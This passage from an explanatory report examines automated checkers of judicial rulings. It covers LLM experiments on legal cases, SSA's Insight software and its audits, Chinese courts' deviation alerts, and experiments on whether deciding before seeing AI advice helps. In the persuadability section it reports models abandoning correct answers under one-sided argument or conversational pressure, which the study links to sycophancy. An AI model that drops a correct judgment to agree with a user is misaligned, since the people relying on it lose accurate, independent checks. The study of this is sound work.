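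Some researchers accept this weakness. In a simulation of a Virginia sentencing tool, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac assumed that detained people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. In the New York bail study, comparing lenient and strict judges could not cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues ran the simulation for that group under several assumptions about what the judges had noticed.

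The recorded outcome may also differ from the one that matters. An arrest is not the same as a crime, and the number of arrests depends partly on how many police officers work in an area. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which courts can record without relying on the police.

Judges also have aims that a forecast leaves out. At sentencing, they usually consider deserved punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another offense. The judge may agree that the burglar is unlikely to reoffend and still choose 39 months because the burglar threatened the woman in her kitchen. An alert that the term is too long for a low-risk offender would then reflect the judge's other aims, not an error in the judge's forecast. This problem, which economists call omitted payoffs, is smaller for bail in New York, where the law restricts what judges may consider.

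### An LLM's own decision

The system can give an LLM the case papers and instruct it to decide the case afresh and explain its result, often several times over. A second step compares this result with the judge's and reports agreement or disagreement, with reasons. This approach needs no database of similar cases, and it can cover legal questions as well as numbers. Its typical failure is a wrong answer with persuasive reasons, which can be harder to dismiss than a bare score.

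The best comparisons with real judges come from experiments in which researchers control the facts. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real war crimes conviction. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether conviction required him to have specifically directed his help toward the crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that required this, which favored reversing the conviction, and the others received one that did not, which favored upholding it. The researchers also varied the defendant's character, which had no legal bearing on the appeal. Some judges read about a remorseful man working for reconciliation, and others about an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal.

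In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, each of the four versions of the same case 25 times. They compared its decisions with those of the judges and of 91 law students who had taken part in a later experiment. The table gives the estimated change in the chance of upholding the conviction, in percentage points.

| Decision-maker | When precedent favored reversal | When the defendant was unsympathetic |
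|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | +15 | +35 |
| Law students | −32 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | −22 | −6 |

Anyone who follows precedent should uphold fewer convictions when it favors reversal. GPT-4o and the students did so, and the defendant's character made little difference to them. The judges were much harsher toward the unrepentant man than the remorseful one. They also upheld more convictions when precedent favored reversal, but with so few judges, this could be due to chance. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was remorseful and precedent favored upholding his conviction. GPT-4o upheld it every time, while most judges reversed it.

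None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written explanations. A checker that examined only those explanations would have found no sign of it, whereas one that decided the case afresh might have reached a different result and prompted a second look. But a mismatch would not prove the judge wrong, because the precedents were persuasive rather than binding and a judge could lawfully depart from them. Posner and Saran conclude that no objective standard shows who decided better. Because GPT-4o resembled students, they suspect it was the worse judge. This is weak evidence, since students could be worse judges overall but better at ignoring a defendant's character.

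In a variation of the experiment closer to what a checker does, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court was right. Precedent had an even stronger effect, but the defendant's character, which had made no clear difference before, also affected the answers. A model may therefore respond to different things when it assesses a ruling than when it decides the same case, so designers would need to test the exact instructions they plan to use. Results also vary between models. Google's later Gemini 3 Pro, which could process the full case file instead of summaries, followed precedent and showed no sympathy effect, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout did show one.

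### Rules, standards and newer models

A more ordinary case produced a larger gap between humans and machines. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann in which 61 federal judges had to choose which state's law applied to a car accident. A badly injured passenger would receive $750,000 under Nebraska law but $250,000 under Kansas law, which capped damages. Some judges had to follow a Wyoming rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to follow a South Dakota standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters treated as the state where both parties lived.

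The judges reached the expected answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro matched it. Neither the judges nor these models favored the more sympathetic party. Older or smaller models did worse, including GPT-4.1, which scored 50%. It applied the law of the shared home state every time, which was correct under the South Dakota standard but wrong under the Wyoming rule. Running GPT-4.1 repeatedly would not have exposed the error, because it gave the same wrong answer each time.

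As a checker, GPT-5 would have disagreed with about 29 of the 61 judges. Such a disagreement would identify a real departure from the law under the Wyoming rule, but it might not under the South Dakota standard, which Posner and Saran think lets a court choose a law other than the shared home state's for various reasons. One judge chose Kansas law partly because the accident, the rental car and the passenger's medical treatment were all there. That looks more like a different use of discretion than a mistake.

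The judges may also have been trying to avoid an unfair result. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the expected answer required it in 46%. They avoided it more often under the flexible standard than under the rule. Legal realists argue that judges improve the law by softening rules that produce injustice. Formalists, who think judges should apply the law as written, would want a checker to flag these rulings. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so they may do better in real cases.

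### How far skilled argument sways a model

The car accident experiment kept the arguments on each side fixed, but in court one side may have a much better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much this matters. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so experts had already disagreed about the answer. Four models wrote short arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges.

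Each advocate model argued for randomly chosen sides, so a judge model that ignored the quality of the arguments should have let each advocate win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from half:

persuadability = difference between the two advocates' wins ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the result is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. The scale runs from 0, where the advocate makes no difference, to 0.5, where the same advocate always wins. Across all pairings, stronger advocates won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63% to more than 90% of the time.

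Some of this influence is desirable, because a judge should respond to a good legal point. Suttle and Lillis gave one copy of an advocate model the arguments from the real case and withheld them from another. The informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though the differences were mostly small. GPT-4o was consistently the least persuasive advocate to the judge models, but neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The study did not test the same arguments on experienced human judges, so it cannot show that the models are easier to persuade.

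Reversing the order of the arguments, which should make no difference, changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, and its answers varied about as much between repeated runs with no arguments. A small version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the highest. A designer could run each case in both orders and issue an alert only when the two answers agree. This would remove some false alarms, but it would also miss some errors.

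A model can also appear independent because it cannot distinguish good arguments from bad ones. The small GPT-5 model had one of the lowest persuadability scores when both sides argued. But when it was given an argument only for the side it had rejected, it switched in 82% of trials. GPT-5.1, a much larger model, switched in 17% to 19%. A checker meant to resist one-sided arguments therefore needs to be tested on them.

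The format of the exchange also mattered. One version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when the prompt contained only the opposing argument, and in 55% when it also contained the model's own earlier answer, as in a conversation. Suttle and Lillis link this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user. If a court used such a model to check rulings, a judge might often get it to withdraw a correct alert by typing in a defense of the ruling. Newer models may change their answers less often, but the test is easy to repeat before a court adopts a model.

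### Testing whether a checker is right

The earlier calculation used assumed rates, with the checker catching 80% of errors and flagging 10% of sound rulings. Measuring these rates requires knowing which rulings are wrong. Researchers can plant errors in sound judgments, as in the *AR-BENCH* example with the missing article. That works for clear mistakes, though the errors judges actually make may be harder to find. It doesn't work for the split decisions that Suttle and Lillis used, because they have no agreed answer.

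Many studies instead measure how often a model agrees with the court. This suits a forecasting tool better than a checker, because a checker that always agreed with the court would never find an error. A model can also score highly because the text it reads contains the court's ruling. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) reports that its system predicts the results of Indian appeals with a score of about 80 out of 100 on a common measure of accuracy. But the documents the system processes include the appeal court's own ruling, which it extracts and compares with what the appellant wanted. The score measures how well the system identifies a result the court has already announced, which is much easier than deciding an open case.

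When the right answer isn't known, well-written reasons are a poor guide to it. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 answers rated by human experts, the thoroughness of the reasoning was almost unrelated to whether the model's result matched the court's, with a correlation of 0.08. LLMs that graded the same reasoning agreed with one another more than with the humans, which matters for any plan to have one model check another.

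Courts that buy these systems often have little evidence of how well they work. "We know surprisingly little about the performance of legal AI systems," Daniel Ho says in Stanford Law School's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem*. A court could gather its own evidence by recording how often appeal judges reverse flagged and unflagged rulings. But it would learn only about cases that somebody appealed, and if the parties can see the alerts, a flag may prompt the appeal. A second judge could instead review a random sample of rulings without knowing which ones the checker flagged. This would avoid both problems, though the two judges may still disagree about the right answer.

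## What happened where such systems were used?

Insight, used at the US Social Security Administration (SSA), and the deviation alerts used in Chinese courts both give automated second opinions, but they have little else in common. Insight checks a disability decision against written rules and does not suggest who should win. The Chinese systems compare a judge's draft with earlier rulings, and a judge who wants to depart from those rulings must explain why to the court's leaders. SSA studied its own system and auditors then examined it, while researchers know the Chinese alerts mainly through fieldwork, official documents and press reports.

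### Disability hearings in the United States

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits to people whose physical or mental condition will stop them working for at least a year or is likely to kill them. A state office makes the first decision on a claim. A claimant who loses can ask for reconsideration by a different official, and then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but must decide cases independently. The judge considers the evidence afresh and can question the claimant, doctors and experts on jobs. A claimant who loses again can go to the Appeals Council, which may leave the decision alone, replace it or send it back to a judge (a remand). The claimant can sue in federal court only after these steps.

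A claimant's chances depend heavily on the judge. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) examined judges who closed more than 200 cases in fiscal year 2023. On average they granted benefits in 57% of their decisions, but individual rates ranged from 6% to 95%. One judge in Newark granted benefits in 11% of decisions, in an office that averaged 60%. Staff attributed the differences to how judges interpret evidence, local health care, and the kinds of work people do in each area. But local conditions cannot explain much of the gap in Newark, because the agency normally assigns cases to judges in rotation.

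Insight looks for mistakes in the written decision, so it does not address these gaps directly. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes Insight's origins and is partly an insider's account, because Glaze developed the software. Before Insight existed, the office that supports the Appeals Council collected data on why cases came back from appeal and concluded that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges and staff took shortcuts that usually led to a decision in line with agency policy, but occasionally did not. A timely reminder could prevent many such mistakes.

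The software depends on the rigid form of a disability decision. The judge must answer up to five questions in a fixed order:

1. Is the claimant still doing substantial paid work?
2. Does the claimant have a severe medical impairment?
3. Is it as serious as one on the agency's official list?
4. If not, can the claimant still do a previous job?
5. If not, can the claimant do any other job, given the claimant's age, education and experience?

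Templates put the answers under predictable headings, where the software can find them. Insight extracts the findings and reasons from the text, then adds facts from the agency's records, such as the claimant's date of birth. It applies fixed rules and statistical models to the combined information to look for about 30 kinds of quality issue. One check tests whether an age-related regulation cited in the decision applies to someone born on that date. If the decision relied on a rule for people over 55 and the claimant was 48, Insight would show an alert and link to the policy. Other checks look for contradictions in a draft, such as a finding that a man can lift no more than ten pounds and a conclusion that he can go back to loading trucks.

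Someone other than the judge often sees the alert first. At the hearing stage, the judge typically gives instructions to a decision writer, who drafts the decision, runs Insight on it and passes it back for the judge to edit and sign. At the Appeals Council, an analyst runs Insight on a decision that a judge has already issued, then recommends what to do with it to an appeals judge or appeals officer (SSA calls both "adjudicators").

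This arrangement could improve the wording of a decision without improving the decision itself. Suppose a judge has overlooked a doctor's opinion that the claimant cannot sit for more than an hour, and Insight flags that the draft never discusses it. The writer could take the question back to the judge, but could also just add a paragraph explaining why the opinion deserves little weight. The judge, busy with other cases, could then sign the draft. The decision would be more likely to survive an appeal, although nobody had reconsidered it.

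### Why Insight proposes no outcome

Insight does not decide any part of a claim or recommend how to fix the problems it flags, and users see a reminder in its interface that an alert is only a prompt for their own analysis. The agency may not press judges to decide a case, or a certain percentage of cases, in a particular way, so agency software that recommended a refusal would look a lot like pressure. The agency also has no set of correct answers to the hardest question, whether a particular person's pain or depression rules out all work, although it does have simpler facts such as the claimant's age.

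SSA built a model that used data from its case systems to estimate each claimant's chance of an award. According to Glaze and colleagues, the agency used these estimates to move likely awards up the queue, but withheld them from adjudicators to avoid prejudicing the result. Officials reported that the model overestimated how many claims would succeed. Because the estimates affected only the order in which cases were decided, a mistaken one could get a claimant an earlier decision but not a more favorable one.

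The Social Security Administration's inventory of AI uses (2024) lists a model with a similar purpose, called PATH, which refers cases likely to end in an award to judges or senior staff for early review. Even without seeing the model's score, a judge who knows how PATH works may infer its prediction from a case's early arrival.

### The internal studies of 2018

In January 2017, the appeals office began a voluntary pilot in which 46 analysts tried Insight on 660 decisions. That August, it opened the software to all its analysts and adjudicators, still on a voluntary basis. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) reports two internal studies of what happened next.

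The larger study covered about 50,000 cases from the first five months of general access. Analysts used Insight 55% to 60% of the time. Users recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for non-users. They also took 4.7 fewer days per case. Adjudicators returned 12.6% of users' cases for more work because of quality problems, compared with 21.5% of non-users' cases.

These differences are large, but the analysts who chose to use Insight may have been more careful to begin with. As an invented example, suppose half of the analysts are careful and get 8% of their cases returned, while the other half get 25% returned, and Insight changes neither rate. If the careful analysts use it on 85% of their cases and the others on 30%, overall use is 57.5%, in line with the study.

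If each group handles 100 cases, 115 of the 200 go through Insight. About 14 of those (12.4%) come back, compared with about 19 (22%) of the 85 handled without Insight. These rates are almost the same as the real ones, even though the software in the example has no effect.

Analysts could also choose whether to use Insight on each case. If they used it on straightforward decisions and skipped the messy ones, the Insight cases would have been quicker and cleaner even without it. The study removed some known sources of delay, such as referrals to medical staff, before calculating the 4.7 days, but that adjustment could not account for differences in skill between analysts. The appeals office could have dealt with both problems by making Insight available for a random half of the cases and comparing the two halves, whether or not analysts used it.

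The error count may also be inflated, because it includes every error an analyst recorded, even if the analyst had accepted a false alert. The lower return rate is somewhat reassuring because it depended on a second person's judgment. However, adjudicators used Insight themselves about a quarter of the time and could have accepted the same false alert.

The second study examined two types of alert and found that their precision, the share that pointed to a real problem, was above 86%. In the earlier example of a checker for whole rulings, only about 30% of flags were correct. Insight has an easier task because it checks narrow points that often have a definite answer. But precision doesn't account for the errors that Insight missed, and the other alerts, nearly 30 types in all, may have been better or worse than these two.

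Neither study tested for automation bias. The appeals office could have tested for it by planting errors that Insight does not check for and comparing how many the analysts found with and without the software. Disability analysts may well miss fewer of these errors than the students in the flight simulation did. But a study that counts only total errors could show a gain even if the analysts had stopped looking for problems that Insight doesn't cover.

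### The 2019 audit

The hearing offices began using Insight at five sites in September 2017 and gave it to all decision writers within a year. They required its use for fully favorable decisions, which grant everything the claimant asked for. Claimants have no reason to appeal these decisions, so a mistake in one is likely to go unnoticed. In fiscal years 2014 and 2015, SSA reviewers checked only 1.6% of favorable hearing decisions before payment began.

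The agency hoped that better drafts would mean fewer remands and so help with its backlog, which had reached 1.1 million hearings in 2016, with an average wait of 543 days. The auditors could not tell whether this had worked. Between April and August 2018, staff at the hearing level ran Insight 6,636 times, and the agency counted the alerts but did not compare the quality of decisions written with and without the software. It could have made this comparison because some offices received Insight months before others. In February 2019, after spending more than $3.4 million on Insight, the agency told the auditors that the software could not guarantee fewer remands, since many other things affect them.

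Fewer remands would also have been hard to interpret, because the remand rate can fall either when judges make fewer mistakes or when writers get better at defending the mistakes judges make. To tell these apart, someone would have to reread the evidence in a sample of cases, which takes far more work than counting remands.

The appeals office had also stopped tracking Insight's performance after the first five months, because staff had to update the reports by hand. The agency's policy office, which is responsible for keeping disability policy consistent, had never reviewed the alerts. Specialists in the appeals office had written the links to policy and other teams there had checked them, but they could still misread a policy. Insight would then repeat the misreading to every user whose decision triggered that check.

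The auditors recommended that SSA measure whether Insight met its goals, decide whether appeals analysts should have to use it, and have the policy office review the alerts. SSA agreed to all three. It also planned to record how often users changed a draft after an alert, though this would not measure whether they were right to change it.

The audit included a survey of 633 employees with access to Insight. Of the 302 who replied, 274 had used it. Their answers differed between the two offices.

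| Answer | Appeals office (204 users) | Hearing offices (70 users) |
|---|---|---|
| The alerts are accurate | 80% | 80% |
| The alerts are useful | 76% | 69% |
| Insight makes my cases faster | 37% | 10% |
| Insight makes my cases slower | 7% | 23% |

One user's comment suggests why the hearing offices saw a smaller gain in speed. Most alerts arrived after the draft was complete, so acting on one meant rewriting part of it, whereas an appeals analyst only has to assess somebody else's decision. The software therefore saves analysts time but adds work for people drafting decisions, which gives them more reason to dismiss its alerts.

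The 80% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because a user who wrongly accepts an alert will remember it as accurate. The written comments are more informative. One user said Insight had found problems he had missed. Another had found several legal errors in a decision for which Insight produced no alert. A more trusting user might have approved that decision, which would have been an omission error. A third received an alert about an assessment of what the claimant could still do, even though the decision followed the appeals office's feedback. In all, 71 users complained that alerts were inaccurate or needed improvement, and 49 said alerts were immaterial to their review.

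Insight was still in use at both the hearing and appeals levels in 2025, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). SSA instructs its staff to treat the output as "a starting point" and holds them responsible for its accuracy. The report relies partly on the agency's earlier inventory and a letter to a senator, and it notes that SSA had recently gone through a large reorganization. Insight's status in late 2026 is less certain. The agency's current page on AI, Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security*, describes its strategy and links to a list of uses, but does not itself mention Insight.

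### Similar cases and deviation alerts in China

China's courts began their "smart court" reforms in the 2010s, when caseloads were growing fast and the public wanted quicker and fairer judgments. In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo uses fieldwork and documents to describe how the courts now check a judge's work. Before ruling, the judge must search for similar cases, which an algorithm selects. Internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as similar.

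The judge then drafts a ruling, and the system compares it with earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. If the draft departs too far from them, by a measure such as the deviation score described earlier, the system issues an alert. Some platforms also propose a correction. To keep the draft, the judge must first justify the departure to the court's leadership.

Suppose the burglar's case came before such a court, and the system predicted 24 months where the judge had written 39. The judge would have to persuade a court leader that the threat to the woman in her kitchen justified another 15 months. The leader would not have heard her testify and might know the case only from a summary and a list of other burglaries. The judge would not have to explain a sentence of 24 months. Court leaders also influence judges' evaluations and promotions, so even a judge with a good explanation may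 prefer not to give it.

Luo argues that this creates a presumption against independent reasoning. Judges start from the outcome the system recommends, then look for precedents to support it. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province described a related system as "multiple-choice justice". That system drafts the whole judgment from templates, so it provides the first opinion rather than a second one. Luo also thinks appeals are losing their value, because a ruling that agrees with the algorithm already seems legitimate when it reaches the higher court.

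Luo's short account is useful evidence of how the alerts feel to the people who receive them. It is much less useful for measuring the alerts' effect, because it does not give the number of judges interviewed, alerts issued or drafts changed. Nobody has published how many of the changed drafts became better or worse. SSA's numbers are flawed, but they can at least be used to argue about whether Insight helped.

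### The official case for consistency

Chinese officials present the alerts as a way to ensure that similar cases end in similar judgments. This matters in a country with millions of cases a year and thousands of local courts. A person who receives twice the usual sentence for an ordinary theft has a real grievance, and the judge may never learn that colleagues elsewhere would have imposed half as much. The American asylum figures show what can happen when nobody compares decisions until years later.

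Alerts that leaders can see also address corruption, which private reminders do not. A judge who has taken a bribe or is doing a favor for a local official already knows the ruling is unusual, so an alert helps only if somebody else sees it. But the leader may be the person asking for the favor, in which case the leader can use the alerts to see which judges have refused.

Leaders of Chinese courts supervised judges' rulings long before the alert software arrived, and one provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo sees closer control over routine cases as well as politically sensitive ones. This is plausible because software can examine every draft, which no court president has time to do. Alerts might instead give most judges more freedom than before if they lead a busy court president to examine five unusual drafts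 and leave the other 95 alone.

Straton Papagianneas, who studies China's courts, reviewed the debate among Chinese scholars in *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?* (2022). He found support for the reform's goals, but also worries about opaque algorithms and judges who come to depend on them. In later work, he and Nino Junius argued that the reforms treat fairness largely as consistency and pursue it by limiting judges' discretion.

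Two of the Chinese critics object to the method itself. Zuo Weimin, a law professor at Sichuan University, has pointed out that the available judgments are incomplete and may not record the real reasons for a decision. A system that learns from them could treat two cases as similar because the documents leave out what made them different. Ji Weidong, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has warned that if AI moves beyond a supporting role, programmers will in effect share the power to judge. The deviation alert already gives them much of that power, because whoever chooses the features that make two burglaries similar also determines which sentences a judge has to defend.

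### Must Chinese judges explain in writing why they reject the AI's advice?

The published rules of China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, do not support the claim that Chinese judges must consult AI on every case and explain in writing if they reject its recommendation. The South China Morning Post reported this in July 2022, other outlets repeated it, and it remains a popular example of machines taking over the courts.

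The Court's guiding opinions on similar-case search, from July 2020, require a search only in some cases, including those going to a meeting of senior judges or to the court's adjudication committee, those where the legal rule is unclear, and those where a court president or division head orders one. The judge handling the case, not the software, is responsible for deciding whether an earlier case is similar. Judges should normally follow the Court's "guiding cases", a small selected set, but may treat other similar cases as reference material.

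One provision does require written reasons when a prosecutor or a party relies on a guiding case. The court must then state in its judgment whether it followed the case and why. This slightly resembles the press claim, but the judge is answering an argument made in court, and the duty would apply even if the party had found the case in a printed book.

In December 2022, five months after the newspaper report, the Court issued separate opinions on AI. The opinions allow judges to choose whether to use AI assistance and to stop using it at any time, and they treat its output as reference material only. Together, the two documents contradict the idea that judges nationwide must consult AI on every case and justify each disagreement with it.

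The practice Luo describes is closer to the newspaper's version. Judges there do have to justify themselves, but to court leaders, and only when a draft triggers an alert. Luo does not say whether they must do so in writing. The December opinions are compatible with this practice, because they let supervisors, too, use AI results as a reference and list deviation alerts among the uses of AI in court management. So even if judges are free to ignore the software, their supervisors may be free to ask them why they did.

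### A private prompt and an alert that superiors see

The two designs would treat the same case differently. Suppose a judge drafts a decision refusing benefits to a woman with a back injury. Insight might flag that the draft accepts her doctor's view that she can stand for two hours a day, but then names a job that requires six. The judge can compare the two passages in a minute and use the file to settle whether the flag is right. A deviation alert would report that judges grant benefits in, say, 80% of similar cases. The judge cannot check that figure against the file, and it may mean either that the refusal is wrong or that this woman's scans were unusually clear.

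A wrong alert from Insight is also easier to reject, because the writer can move on without asking permission, whereas the Chinese judge needs an argument that will satisfy a superior. The Chinese judge may therefore change a ruling to avoid that conversation, even without trusting the machine or believing the alert is right. Training may reduce automation bias by teaching people when the machine fails, but it will do little for a judge who already knows that the alert is wrong.

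American managers also collect a great deal of information, so the contrast is only partial. Since April 2018, SSA has been able to track each individual's use of Insight in hearing offices. According to the agency's catalog entry for the data, *INSIGHT* (2020), information about the content and quality of decisions can be used in fraud-detection models and workload analyses. Managers can also choose from more than 100 reports on the hearing process, some of which track each judge's allowance rate. Glaze and colleagues suggest that when an agency collects data on how its staff work, managers could promise not to use it in performance evaluations.

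SSA nevertheless treats unusual judges quite differently from the Chinese courts that Luo describes. The 2025 audit picked out the 12 judges with the highest allowance rates and the 12 with the lowest. SSA had reviewed samples of decisions by half of these 24 judges and identified problems such as findings without enough evidence. But it disciplined none of the 24 that year, and the auditors concluded that an extreme rate does not by itself show that decisions are wrong. SSA looks at a judge's record over many cases, usually after the decisions are final. In the Chinese courts, leaders become involved while the judge can still change the ruling, so they can affect the result for the person in court.

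Leaving unusual judges alone also has a drawback. The Appeals Council agreed with more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed from most of the 24 judges. But it checks whether enough evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error or abused their discretion, so in a close case a grant and a refusal could both pass. The judge who grants 11% of claims in Newark and a colleague who grants 60% may both write decisions that survive review, even though some claimants would have won before one and lost before the other.

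Insight has the same limitation. A judge who refuses nearly everyone can produce drafts that cite the right regulations, address the five questions in order and contain no contradictions. Five years after Insight reached the hearing offices, judges' allowance rates still ranged from 6% to 95%, compared with 9% to 100% in 2010. The number of judges who granted more than 70% of claims fell by two-thirds over that period, but the auditors do not link the fall to Insight, and much else changed too.

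To reduce these gaps, SSA would have to compare outcomes, as the Chinese courts do, but it could do so without copying the rest of the Chinese design. It could privately show the judge in Newark how the judge's decisions compare with those of colleagues who draw cases from the same rotation, along with a few of the refused cases that those colleagues would have been most likely to grant. Nobody would need to approve the judge's next decision. A judge with such firm views might not change anything in response.

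## Does it help if the judge decides first?

One safeguard is to hide the checker's prediction until the judge has recorded a provisional decision. The burglary judge would enter 39 months and only then learn that the checker predicted 24. The judge can't anchor on a figure they haven't seen. Because they have already weighed the evidence, they should also be able to say what the prediction leaves out, such as the threat to the woman in her kitchen.

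Experiments partly support this argument. Deciding first keeps wrong advice from affecting the initial judgment, but people can still abandon a correct answer once they see the advice.

### The first judgment and the final one

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues ran two experiments on this question in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). In the first, 150 people in Spain, few of whom had any background in law, each judged three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed toward guilt or all toward innocence. The researchers scripted a supposed AI system that rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, and the researchers did not tell participants how often it made mistakes.

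About half the participants saw the AI's rating first and had to confirm it or change it to high, medium or low. They then gave their own judgment. The others took the same two steps in the opposite order.

| Participants who answered correctly | Decided first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, case with wrong advice | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or changing the wrong advice | 43.2% | 34.2% |
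| Own judgment, both cases with correct advice | 35.1% | 63.2% |

In the case with wrong advice, people who decided first did much better before they saw the advice, when 49 of 74 had the right answer. After they saw it, the number fell to 32. That is 43.2%, compared with 34.2% of the people who did not decide first, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Of the 74 people who decided first, only ten ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong rating, while 32 chose "medium". Those 32 seem to have compromised between the witnesses' evidence and the AI's rating. A judge cannot compromise on a verdict but can easily do so on a sentence, for example by reducing it from 39 months to 31. If 39 months was right, the alert has made the sentence eight months too short, but a court that counted only fully accepted alerts would record this one as rejected.

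In the last row of the table, the people who decided first did worse, but they gave those judgments before seeing any advice on the case. The row shows that correct advice helped the people who saw it, but it isn't clear evidence against deciding first, because the others might have used the advice well afterward.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. Agudo and colleagues removed the more ambiguous witness statements, so the answers should have been obvious. Participants now rated the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing wrong advice before deciding still moved the average rating about ten points toward the AI's answer. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average was 18.1 for people who decided first and 28.2 for people who saw the advice first. When the witnesses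 pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8.

When the advice was correct, the two groups no longer differed significantly, so the large benefit of seeing it first in the earlier experiment may have been due to chance or to that experiment's cruder scale. When the advice was wrong, deciding first again made little difference to final answers. Of the people who decided first, 31.3% got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the advice first.

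The advice in both experiments may have been harder to resist than a court checker's would be, because at the last step even people who had decided first had to confirm or modify the AI's rating instead of their own. A checker could show judges their own ruling and let them keep or change it.

*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) tested something closer to that arrangement. In the study, 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, predicted whether each of 50 real defendants from Florida would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a program's prediction, with their own answer still visible, and predicted again. They changed only 7.6% of their predictions, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. Deciding first may explain some of the contrast with the Spanish experiments, but so may the different task, or participants'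 knowledge that the program was right only 68% of the time.

### Small gains in larger experiments

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several ways of presenting a risk score. (This is Yiling Chen, not the economist Daniel Chen.) In one task, 1,156 people each read profiles of 40 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again before trial. In another, 732 people estimated the chance that borrowers would default on loans. Each prediction earned a score:

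score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who estimates a defendant's risk at 20% therefore scores 0.96 if the event does not happen and 0.36 if it does.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People with no advice | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the advice at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who decided first: first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
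| People who decided first: final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who made a prediction before seeing the tool's advice did better than any other group of people, but they beat those who saw the advice at once by only about 0.01. Roughly 70% of their gain over people with no advice was already present in their first predictions, apparently because they had learned from the tool's predictions in earlier cases. The tool alone still did better than any group that used it.

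Deciding first also did not help people tell good advice from bad. Each person saw a different set of 40 cases, so the tool was more accurate for some people than for others. In the decide-first group, the more accurate the tool was for a person, the lower that person tended to rate its accuracy. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalyzed the data on defendants and found that people's first predictions were more accurate than the tool's 36% of the time. In about a third of those cases, or more than one in ten of all predictions, people made their prediction worse after seeing the tool's.

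Deciding first is one example of cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an easy answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

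When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time. The forcing designs raised this to 27%, but people with no AI reached 49%. The three designs did about equally well, so committing to an answer first may help no more than a pause does, though the experiment was too small to rule out modest differences between the designs.

Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference, with 57% of ingredients right against 56%. Since people did much better where the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse where it was right, by roughly five percentage points. Whether forcing helps overall therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the earlier example of a whole-ruling checker, 70% of the flags were false alarms. If the alerts that SSA tested are typical, a court with a checker like that would have much more to gain from making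 judges think first than a court with Insight.

Judges may be reluctant to accept such a design. In the meal experiment, people did better against wrong advice in the arrangements they liked and trusted less. Also, on the full task, which included choosing a replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thought benefited.

Newer work with LLMs also suggests that making a first attempt alone helps. *Thinking Twice* (2026) reports that people solved brain teasers better when they had to attempt them alone before seeing ChatGPT's answers than when they had its help from the start. This supports the idea that a first attempt makes people think, but because the answers were always helpful, the experiment cannot show whether it also protects them from a persuasive mistake.

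The participants in all these experiments were members of the public, mostly working online for small payments. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that judges differ in their experience of such tools and in local attitudes to jail, which would blur the comparison. But judges also hear witnesses, write reasons and answer for their rulings, and any of these could make them more or less open to a machine's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find substantial gaps in the research on how judges respond to AI advice and how their responses vary.

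### Defending the first answer

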